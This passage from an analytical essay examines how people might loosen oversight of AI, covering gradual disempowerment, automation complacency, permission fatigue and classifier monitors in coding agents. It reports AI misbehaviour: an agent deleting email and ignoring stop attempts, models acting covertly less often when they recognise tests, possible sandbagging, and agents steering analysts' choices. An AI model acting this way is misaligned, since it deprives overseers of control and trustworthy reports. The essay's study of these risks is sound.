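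The essay supports this with real incidents. At OpenAI, a coding error reversed the training signal, so a model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. At Meta, the director of alignment for its superintelligence group connected an AI agent to her email. The agent began deleting messages and ignored her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer. Another agent at Meta posted advice without approval, and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data to colleagues who weren't allowed to see it.

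These cases show that skilled people at leading companies make basic mistakes with AI. The email case is the closest to a loosening step, since a safety specialist gave an agent access that she couldn't quickly take back. But people noticed all three failures and could stop or correct them, so the cases are better evidence that a warning shot will occur than that people will ignore a large one.

If Kendiukhov is right, a scheming AI can make mistakes and still survive. The earlier arithmetic assumed that one slip was enough to expose an AI, so an AI that slipped in 1% of tests had a 37% chance of lasting through 100 of them. If people act on only one slip in ten, that AI is as likely to survive as one that slips a tenth as often among people who always act. Its chance of lasting through 100 tests rises to about 90%, and it has a 61% chance of lasting through 500.

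The clumsy AI would also leave evidence, slipping about five times in 500 tests. People would have good reason to distrust it but would fail to act. Better tests would produce more reports that people ignore, so it would help more to decide beforehand which findings will stop a project and to give somebody the authority to stop it.

Kendiukhov's argument therefore weakens the common objection that takeover stories need an implausibly patient and careful AI. On this argument, early good behaviour also matters less, because people who overlook bad behaviour don't need to see much good behaviour first. Harms made a similar point about *AI 2027*, predicting that managers would treat a misbehaving AI like a difficult employee.

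One commenter on the essay objected that less capable AI would be much less likely to kill everyone. AI development depends on chip factories, laboratories and working software, so if people were careless enough to let a clumsy AI survive, the resulting disaster might leave many survivors but prevent anyone from building a stronger AI. For example, AI-generated scams and faulty code could make the internet almost unusable, which would stop large-scale AI research.

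Another commenter hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful. That is plausible for failures with an obvious cause, as with NeuroMorph after the hospital deaths. A near miss would help less if officials blamed a single employee or a foreign enemy and left the system running.

A third commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo doesn't regard the US government in *AI 2027* as competent. The reply was that many scenarios do assume incompetence, "just not enough of it". The six committee members who vote to keep using Agent-4 at least read the memo and argue about it. In the futures Kendiukhov has in mind, the memo might never reach a committee, and Agent-4 would not need a good record to defend itself.

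## Gradual disempowerment: control given up without a verdict that AI is safe

In the futures Kendiukhov describes, people see an AI misbehaving and fail to act. People could also lose control without any AI misbehaving, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted a version that year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that the economy, culture and governments have served people partly because they depended on people's work and judgement, and that this reason disappears as AI replaces both. People could lose control in this way without anyone deciding that AI is safe.

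The result resembles the scenario in Part I of "What failure looks like", where AI systems pursue easily measured targets. Kulveit and colleagues focus more on what institutions do once people are no longer useful to them.

People can hand over a decision without losing power. A patient who lets a surgeon operate, for example, can still choose a different surgeon next time. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), the existential danger begins when people permanently lose the means to change the objectives and rules that AI works under, or to take back the authority they gave it. This could happen even if people remain numerous and well off.

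### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit summarised the argument a few days later in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He wrote that, to the extent that civilisation serves human interests, it does so mostly because people are extremely useful to it. People also have explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. But much of the pressure on institutions is implicit and exists because they would stop working if people stopped taking part.

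Employers have to offer wages that people will accept. People spend those wages, so companies make what people want. If AI does the work and makes the business decisions, companies can do without human employees, and people without savings have little to spend.

Culture is the least obvious case. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson disagrees with much of the paper but thinks it makes a great point about culture. Until now, a culture could last only if it kept its members productive enough to stay alive. A movement that persuaded its followers to stop growing food would soon have lost them to starvation. If machines grow the food, and also write and spread the movement's messages, the movement could flourish while its human members do badly.

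Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, describes the political outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear as an AI-run bureaucracy that is effective but gives citizens no way to take part.

Losing influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others. People without wages need government support just as the government is losing its reasons to care what they think. Companies that own the AI can pay for the programmes and posts that shape public opinion, and public opinion affects which laws pass.

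Kulveit says people he talks to often avoid this point by expecting another system to solve the problem. If he says workers will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. If he says the state will have less reason to do so, they answer that democratic culture will make it do so. He accepts that each answer is reasonable on its own, but says the same cause is weakening all three systems at once.

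Suppose the economy, culture and the state each have a 50% chance of staying responsive to people, and any one of them could rescue the other two. The chance that all three fail is one in eight if they fail independently, but it could be close to one in two if a common cause makes them tend to fail together. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect a common cause, but they don't estimate how closely the failures would be linked.

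### A state without taxpayers or soldiers

If a democratic government got 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending and 20% from company profits, a strike by half the workforce would cut its revenue by about 40%, before counting the damage to profits. The government would also need police and soldiers to break the strike, and some of them might refuse because they had relatives among the strikers.

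Over the next twenty years, AI takes over most jobs. Automated companies supply 90% of government revenue, so a strike by half of the remaining workers would cost the government only 5% of it. Drones do most of the policing, so fewer officers could refuse an order. The country still holds elections and has repealed no rights. But the government now risks much less by ignoring an election result, which once could have brought the country to a standstill.

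Most citizens live on a monthly payment from the state. When electricity runs short, officials have to choose between homes and data centres, which fund nearly everything, including the monthly payments. Protecting the data centres makes sense for that year's budget. But after many such decisions, citizens have less of what they would need to demand a different decision.

In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit compares such a country to today's oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they don't rely on most of their citizens for taxes. Oil states are evidence that a government's source of income affects how it treats people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established democracies may be more likely to stay democratic than the comparison suggests.

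The comparison also doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion, because people rule oil states. In the example, most citizens have lost power to ministers and company owners. For humanity as a whole to lose power, the ministers and owners would have to lose it too.

In the comments under Davidson's essay, Kulveit illustrates this further step with the British monarchy. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name. The monarch once had a large say over taxes and could spend the proceeds, but now has almost no say. Leaders of automated governments and companies might likewise keep their titles while decisions are made elsewhere.

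Another commenter replied that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining power with those examples in mind. On this reading, the monarchy's history looks more like a violent takeover followed by some peaceful surrenders. The commenter allowed that persuasion also played a part, since kings and aristocrats read commoners who argued for giving the people more power. The monarchy shows that a formal title can outlast real power, but it is a poor precedent for people losing power without noticing.

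### Why a company would automate anyway

CBS News illustrates the loosening step with an imaginary manufacturer called Hammer Co., whose owner likes the workers and has known their families for years. A technology company starts selling robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and run the business at far lower cost. The owner would rather not buy them, but a competitor does, and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must automate or go out of business.

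The owner's opinion of the AI's goals hardly matters. Even if a reliable laboratory found a one-in-five chance that the robots would cause serious trouble in twenty years, the company would still fail this year without them. A worse test result might have stopped the researchers in Bostrom's story, but it would stop Hammer Co. only if a government also restrained its competitors.

Nobody would buy the robots without some record of success, but that record only has to show that they do their job well, not what they would do with more power.

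Human control can shrink even if no company changes its policy. Suppose 100 companies start at equal size. Ninety require a person to approve every major decision, and they grow by 5% a year. The other ten leave those decisions to AI and grow by 20%. Within 17 years, the ten account for more than half of the total business. After 30 years they account for 86%, even though the other ninety still require human approval.

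This result depends on companies that require human approval growing more slowly than the others. If approval prevents expensive mistakes, they might grow as fast or faster. Kulveit and colleagues argue that machines will become more competitive than people in almost every role, which would widen the gap in growth. They don't measure how much a company loses by keeping people in charge of its largest decisions, and those decisions may be rare enough that it loses very little.

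People will probably face this pressure first from other people who use AI. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. An essay on LessWrong, *Why We Might Freely Relinquish Our Autonomy to AI*, describes a study in which people who follow AI advice get more of the available resources, so those who decide for themselves are at a greater disadvantage as more people follow it.

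Richard Ngo gives a historical parallel in *Economic Efficiency Often Undermines Sociopolitical Autonomy* (2026). American companies moved so much manufacturing abroad that, according to Ngo, even most US military supply chains came to depend on Chinese production. The savings were immediate and easy to count, but the loss of autonomy was hard to measure because it would matter most in a conflict that might never happen. Ngo mentions the counterargument that mutual dependence makes war less likely, but he thinks the United States gave up autonomy while China kept its own and even gained some.

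Companies could move factories to China without first concluding that its government was friendly, so the case is good evidence that competition can make a country dependent on a rival it doesn't trust. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the United States kept its government and army and could still decide to rebuild the factories.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will lead people to loosen their control over AI. Companies already compete, and they have often automated work for this reason. The paper gives less support for the claims that competition will extend to nearly every important decision and that people won't be able to reverse the loss of control.

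### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had worked through a similar story four years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A "multipolar" world has many powerful actors instead of a single dominant one.

Several companies start selling software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, including settling quarrels among staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing start trading mainly with one another, and eventually this "production web" can run without anything from outside. The companies replace their human workers and give them generous retirement packages.

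Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators then lose the records they would need to see what the companies are doing. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether they are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are certain that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen.

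Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract business. Stricter countries do the same or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but this would mean a civil war against the companies and everybody who depends on them.

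Critch's essay uses the repetition to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even though different people may lead at different times, and somebody who wanders off will usually catch up. In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers, so aligning or shutting down a single AI might not help much.

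Nobody in the story adopts the software because it has proved safe, but its good results make it harder to stop later. As Critch describes it, the main test in American competition law is whether consumers are better off, and consumers are getting excellent goods at very low prices. A lawyer bringing a case would have trouble showing any harm.

Good results matter even more in a fast version of the scenario, where automated organisations trade in a new digital currency. They build free houses for huge numbers of people, give some homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation, and choose which news people see. The public feels that humanity has won the lottery, and governments respond slowly because the organisations seem beneficial. This comes close to inferring safety from good behaviour, but it better explains why people don't intervene than why they adopted the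 technology.

Critch argues for the competitive pressure partly by telling readers that if they find the stories easy to imagine, it is probably because market forces like these seem realistic. He gives much less support for the claim that the companies' goals would be incompatible with human life. He says that their real objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which training has tuned for productive business practices. Such objectives would be hard to inspect, but people could still own an opaque, very productive company and receive its profits. Without the claim about goals, the story might end with a few very rich owners instead of extinction.

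### Passages that do rely on trust

Kulveit and colleagues say that "the perceived value that AI systems can bring" drives disempowerment in the short term. Early benefits therefore matter in their account, as in Critch's. A government that found AI useless would not adopt it, even under pressure from rivals.

Some of the passages that Davidson quotes go further and imply a form of trust in AI. In one, politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. A politician who asks for such advice must think it is worth having. Another passage suggests that people may come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized". People who thought this would be rating AI above humans.

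In both passages, people trust the AI's competence. That trust might come from ordinary experience, as it does for OpenBrain's managers with Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, and it might well be justified. But it would be a mistake to treat good legal drafting as evidence that the AI will protect citizens' influence over the law. Kulveit and colleagues say that reliance on AI advice "may" grow, which is plausible, but they mostly assert this and give no evidence on how quickly politicians would come to rely on the advice.

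Trust could also grow after people have given up control. Davidson suggests this while trying to make the best case for a view he doubts. He notes that people like an ideology that makes sense of what they are already doing. If a company has to hand decisions to AI to compete, its managers may come to believe that AI deserves the authority, that what happens in twenty years doesn't matter, or that AI would be a worthy successor to humanity.

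This reverses the usual order of the trust ratchet. Competition leads people to hand over a decision to AI, and they then adopt beliefs that make it easier to hand over the next. A survey that found widespread trust in AI would not show whether the trust or the handover came first.

### Would aligned advisers warn people?

Davidson thinks disempowerment of all humans is unlikely if developers solve alignment, because the few dozen people who lead the most important governments and AI companies could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where their policies were heading. The assistants would tell them that they were about to lose power, and they would have strong selfish reasons to agree on a different course. There would be few enough of them to negotiate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

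Kulveit's main reply is that "aligned" doesn't specify whom the AI serves. In *Shell Games and Flinches*, he points out that a powerful company or government will probably have built any superintelligent AI, after weaker AI has already changed how that institution works. The AI is unlikely to be one person's faithful representative running in their garage. He later illustrated the dilemma to Davidson with the US government. If its AIs serve the state in general, officials may end up approving whatever the AIs propose. If they serve the President personally, the country has moved towards dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist.

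Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals, and why AIs that served the state wouldn't pursue its formal aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit thinks people at the top of large institutions often serve the institution more than they direct it. But most leaders notice threats to their own position, and those with a truthful adviser should notice them sooner.

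Leaders may still not want such an adviser. One commenter asked why political leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad ones. Davidson imagines companies that stop selling AI that is truthful on certain subjects, because its answers make the companies look bad and customers prefer to be flattered. Staff at these companies might also deceive themselves. But he doubts that honesty would hurt sales this much. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

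People might also accept the bargain even after an honest adviser has explained it, so a warning is of limited use. Davidson, arguing for a view he doubts, describes people who can compete only by using AIs that spend more than 99% of what they produce on worthless goals of their own. Suppose such an AI multiplies a person's output by 1,000 and keeps 99% of it. The person becomes ten times richer. If everybody accepts the same offer, everybody becomes ten times richer, but people control only 1% of the economy.

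In the comments, one of the paper's authors described a similar offer that an AI might make to a leader. The leader would be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which the AI would take over the leader's domain and do as it pleased. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to accept, because those who refused might not stay powerful long enough to carry out a better plan.

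Davidson considers this a case of misalignment, since a leader with an aligned AI could hand over to something that represented the leader's interests. The author replied that people may have to choose between safety and performance even when a method for aligning AI exists. If the aligned version is slower or more expensive, competition could keep people from using it. They disagree mainly about how large these disadvantages would be. If they are tiny, Davidson's argument is very hard to resist, but if alignment reduces a company's output by a tenth every year, a company that uses aligned AI may lose to one that doesn't, even with the best advice.

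Leaders could escape the dilemma by agreeing that everybody will make the sacrifice. Davidson expects such an agreement to be fairly easy, but he also points out that one country's AI can't confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting the other AI's code and training data, which no country wants a foreign AI to see. The inspections in Plan A are meant to solve the same problem.

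### Owners, consumers and voters

Davidson also argues that people could keep their economic power after losing their jobs. If AIs do all the work without wages, the income goes to the people who own the machines, and AIs could invest it for them. Even if AIs earned wages, competition among copies might push them down to the cost of running a copy, so AIs would save very little. Governments could also tax AIs' income at more than 50%.

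Kulveit answered that property and taxation both rely on state enforcement, so this solution puts a greater burden on the state. Davidson pointed out that both already rely on the state completely. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf replied that a worker whose savings are all stolen can go on earning, but a pensioner whose pension is stolen may starve. People who live on investments or state payments have no wages to fall back on if the state stops protecting them.

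The same commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, so they would struggle to share in the largest gains. Another reader objected that such rules exclude AIs at least as much as people. The rules favour those with access, and Davidson agreed that wealth would probably become concentrated among a small group. If he is right, most people would keep little of humanity's wealth, even though humans would still own it.

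Davidson expects people with money to keep their influence over culture too, since people will choose which films, posts and songs to consume even if AI produces most of them. Kulveit thinks this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He says that anonymous X accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson replies that the comparison is imperfect because people would own the AIs that produce culture.

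Another commenter argued that a small amount of money could protect human culture. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire partly because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI may make wit so cheap that groups defending human interests could produce equally engaging material with 1% of the funding. This would help as long as people could find that material, which might depend on who owned the platforms.

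The links between the economy, culture and the state could also protect people. These systems serve people fairly well now, and Davidson asks why they wouldn't go on correcting one another. Wealthy citizens could fund journalism, journalism could influence elections, and elected governments could protect citizens' wealth. Kulveit and colleagues show that the same links could spread a failure, but not that it would spread faster than people could correct it.

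### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback only where it makes the danger worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe with little opposition. Jedlička expects political movements, countermovements and serious conflict, and expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds.

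Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe is coming. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay, accepts that concentrated power may be the default path, but argues that people, institutions and legislators can decide how much efficiency to trade for safety and personal freedom.

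Jedlička makes a strong case against treating the decline as automatic, but resistance is more effective while institutions still need people. In the earlier example, twenty years of automation took away most of a strike's force, so a movement that formed in the first few years would have far more power than an angrier one that formed later. Critch also includes resistance in his story, but he gives no argument for his claim that governments could not stop the production web without a civil war.

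Conflict might also speed up the loss of control. Governments might automate their police sooner if they feared unrest, or their armies sooner if they feared a foreign enemy. Jedlička's historical examples give good reason to expect reversals and surprises, but they don't show which side would win.

### Whether there would be time to respond

Many researchers think something else would go wrong first. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic review of the paper, says that other disasters could happen earlier, faster and more dramatically, but that gradual disempowerment would still threaten a world that had survived them. Kulveit agrees that his argument matters most if people don't lose control rapidly first. He adds that the gradual process makes coups more likely, presumably because a country that needs few soldiers and officials has fewer people who could refuse to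 take part.

Davidson doubts that the gradual version could last long enough. It is most distinctive if AIs are slightly misaligned for many years but never seek power. In that time, people could have millions of superintelligent AIs work on alignment. If these AIs were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would improve the next. If they deliberately sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary takeover. He allows that AIs might lack the motivation to solve the problem and not try to hide this, but he expects people to notice. He guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

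He also thinks much of this work can wait. An attempted coup may be visible only when it is too late to stop, whereas a slow decline would give people time to study it and respond, with help from better AI. This is a reasonable argument about priorities if people can recognise the decline while they can still reverse it.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may miss subtle losses of control in military systems until they have already ceded authority. Gradual disempowerment still has no formal definition, and nobody has identified the thresholds beyond which human influence would be too weak to recover. Without these, a general could truthfully report that people approve every strike even if officers no longer rejected any of the AI's recommendations.

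A first step, according to CBS News, is to track which jobs AI is taking over. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wants companies to go further and add "strategic friction", which means requiring people to do part of the work at set points so that they keep the skills to notice and correct mistakes. This would preserve some ability to reverse course, but it would also slow the work down. A company that adopted it alone could end up in the same position as Hammer Co., so the requirement would probably have to apply to its competitors too.

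## Do people relax scrutiny after early success? The evidence

Mitchell's "strategic friction" resembles a remedy that psychologists developed for automation complacency, the tendency of people to get worse at monitoring a machine that usually works. People monitor better if the machine hands the task back to them now and then, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which reproduces the complacency effect in a computer model.

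In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed faults, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. They caught about a third of them when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed this and later research. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Because it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, they explained it by how people divide their attention. An operator with three tasks who keeps watching a gauge that never goes wrong has less attention for the other two.

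In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a long run of correct operation, which is the moment that matters most in the takeover scenarios. They distinguished wrong advice, which people may follow, from missing advice, where people may not notice what the machine has overlooked. Researchers presenting at NASA argued that the more of a job a machine does, the more it helps when it works and the more trouble it causes when it fails. They thought people would cope better with failures if they could see what the machine was doing.

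This research supports the loosening step, though it suggests that people can relax scrutiny without first concluding that a system is safe. The volunteers in the simulator were busy, and the system gave them little reason to check it. The experiments also tested individuals for a few hours at a time, and a weakness in individuals need not build up in an institution over the years. An airline that knows its pilots grow complacent, for example, can schedule manual flying.

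### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes software, runs commands and changes files on the user's computer. At first it asked permission for each action by default, though users could turn on automatic approval. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

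The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users still do some of the checking, but they do it while the agent works instead of before each step.

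The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It adds that some users may be changing a default setting they never liked. Another possible explanation is that people who distrusted the agent stopped using it long before their 750th session. The experienced group would then look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

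The interruptions are encouraging evidence that somebody was watching at those moments, but we can't tell from them how many mistakes went by while nobody was. Among tasks that developers ran through Anthropic's programming interface, people also had some oversight of 87% of simple ones but only 67% of complex ones, such as writing a compiler, as TechRadar reported in *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*. A complex task probably has too many steps for anyone to approve one at a time.

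Trust may not be the main reason people hand work to AI. The investor Tom Tunguz cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools but only 29% trusted them, a lower share than before. Two-thirds complained that AI's code was almost right but not quite. These developers used AI because it was useful or because everyone else did, which supports the competition route better than the inference route.

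### Fifty permission requests

Asking permission for every command doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93% in March and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the company reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, and a better test is whether people refuse the commands they should.

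Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

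The drop from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from a trust ratchet, but it has two possible causes. Fifty harmless requests may have persuaded people that the next would be harmless, or fifty clicks may have tired them out regardless of what the requests contained. The 1993 experiment suggests that the machine's track record plays some part, since equally busy volunteers did much better when its performance was uneven.

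The 17% is more striking than the drop, because it means that five out of six testers missed the danger before they had seen much of the tool's work in the session. Some had probably learned to trust similar tools in earlier work, and they had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them. Kendiukhov's suspicion that people may need little persuading to be careless fits this result better than Bostrom's picture of trust built up over years.

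Poor checking also makes a clean record less informative. In the worked example at the start, 500 clean tests raised confidence in an AI from 80% to 99.8%, assuming reviewers noticed every slip. If they noticed only one slip in twenty, the same record would raise confidence to only about 84%.

Many users had stopped answering permission requests. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Almost half had written rules that approved certain commands automatically, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic did not report how many people later tightened their settings.

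### Replacing the human check

Anthropic responded by taking the user out of most of these decisions. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look risky. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have let through, and another 110 would have got past both.

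On this evidence, auto mode catches far more than a typical user does, so the change didn't simply loosen scrutiny. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make it, since business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

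As in Christiano's 2021 story, people are handing the checking to machines. People can still test the classifier against commands they know to be dangerous, which they couldn't do with the machines in that story. Apollo Research, an AI safety company in London, spent two weeks attacking it with artificial cases, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But an agent trying to do harm would look for the attacks the classifier still misses, and it might find others that nobody had thought to test.

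Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible, but the research on complacency suggests that reviewers may find this hard to do well, because they will be getting much less practice than they used to and most of the changes they see will be fine.

Users are more demanding about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code proposes for whole tasks. Anthropic's economic research describes a division of labour in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. Checking plans is a good use of limited attention if the agent makes honest mistakes, such as misunderstanding the request. It is a weaker defence against sabotage, because a scheming agent could submit an excellent plan and hide the damage in the details of the work.

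### Analysts who thought the decision was their own

People may also approve a plan because the agent has talked them into it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to do a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The analysts had to judge whether a fictional farm advice programme worked and whether a cooperative should expand it. The analysis involved four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options.

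The researchers secretly told each agent to favour one option, chosen at random. The agent was allowed to argue for that option but not to distort the data, and it had to give way if the evidence went against it. The choices matched the agent's assigned preference 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* that some analysts had stated a preference before the AI agent argued its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments to explain at least one decision, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% credited it. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

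The effect on that recommendation was smaller. 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme to every farm when the agent's preferred methods pointed towards doing so, compared with 36% when the agent favoured a different approach. The overall effect on recommendations fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in the researchers' main analysis, according to *Studio Anthropic* on the Italian site TecnoAndroid.

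Following a good argument for a reasonable option is not careless, and the analysts might have followed a well-prepared colleague just as often. The agents were also told to persuade, and the trial covered only one task. Even so, the result is a problem for any safeguard that depends on people making the important decisions. The analysts entered the final choices themselves, but most of those choices matched the options randomly assigned to the agent.

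The trial makes it more believable that OpenBrain's staff in *AI 2027* would repeat Agent-3's reassurances as their own opinion. According to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin worried that an AI's initial leanings could affect policy decisions, including those about AI safety.

Other experiments have used wrong advice. In July 2026 Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. TecnoAndroid reports that a wrong hint from an AI made people much less willing to admit ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying them for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only a little.

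None of these people watched the AI succeed over a long period during the experiment, so any trust they had either predated it or formed within minutes. This makes the inference route look quicker than it is in the scenarios, at least when people are judging an AI's competence.

### Models that behave better when they recognise a test

Whether a good record justifies less scrutiny depends partly on whether models behave the same way outside tests. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately hides or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. Across 26 evaluations, o3's rate of covert actions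 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

A company could easily take that improvement as a reason to trust the model with more. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in an alignment test. When the researchers altered this part of the reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were in a test, and more often if they didn't. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

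Greater recognition of tests is unlikely to explain the whole drop in covert actions. Suppose that o3 never acted covertly in a test it recognised, and that training changed only how many tests it recognised. Its rate of covert action in unrecognised tests would then have been at least 13% both before and after training, so it would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests to reach an overall rate of 0.4%. Training probably did reduce the behaviour itself, although a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

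Those models are now old, and the problem has not gone away. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report warned that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. They may also understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe. A model could deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, possibly to get itself deployed or monitored less.

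This is good evidence against treating test results as a reason to loosen control, but much weaker evidence that companies are making that mistake, since they published these warnings themselves.

### More work than anyone can read

Mythos, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, makes fewer careless mistakes than earlier models and is more often honest. Zvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that people would therefore probably give the model more responsibility and supervise it less actively, so its failures would do more damage. Anthropic likewise said that a model could be its best aligned so far and still have the most dangerous alignment failures.

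AI companies have handed a great deal of work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents did less work than the people. At Anthropic the ratio reached six to one in August, according to Inc. Russia. Claude's sessions there spent 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply, and Anthropic estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

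These figures resemble an early stage of Cotra's story, in which people check a shrinking share of Alex's work even though nobody has cut oversight. And if managers see that agents spend most of their time waiting for people, an obvious way to speed up the work is to let the agents wait less.

OpenAI's follow-up report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The agents were best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). Monitoring a training run is a kind of checking, so agents have made some of their fastest progress on work that people might use to oversee AI.

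OpenAI also asked its staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The company was measuring how much researchers valued the agents, but the answers also indicate how hard it would be to go back to working without them. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. The experts who ran them still work at OpenAI and could start again, whereas the hospital that stopped replacing its pharmacists no longer had that option.

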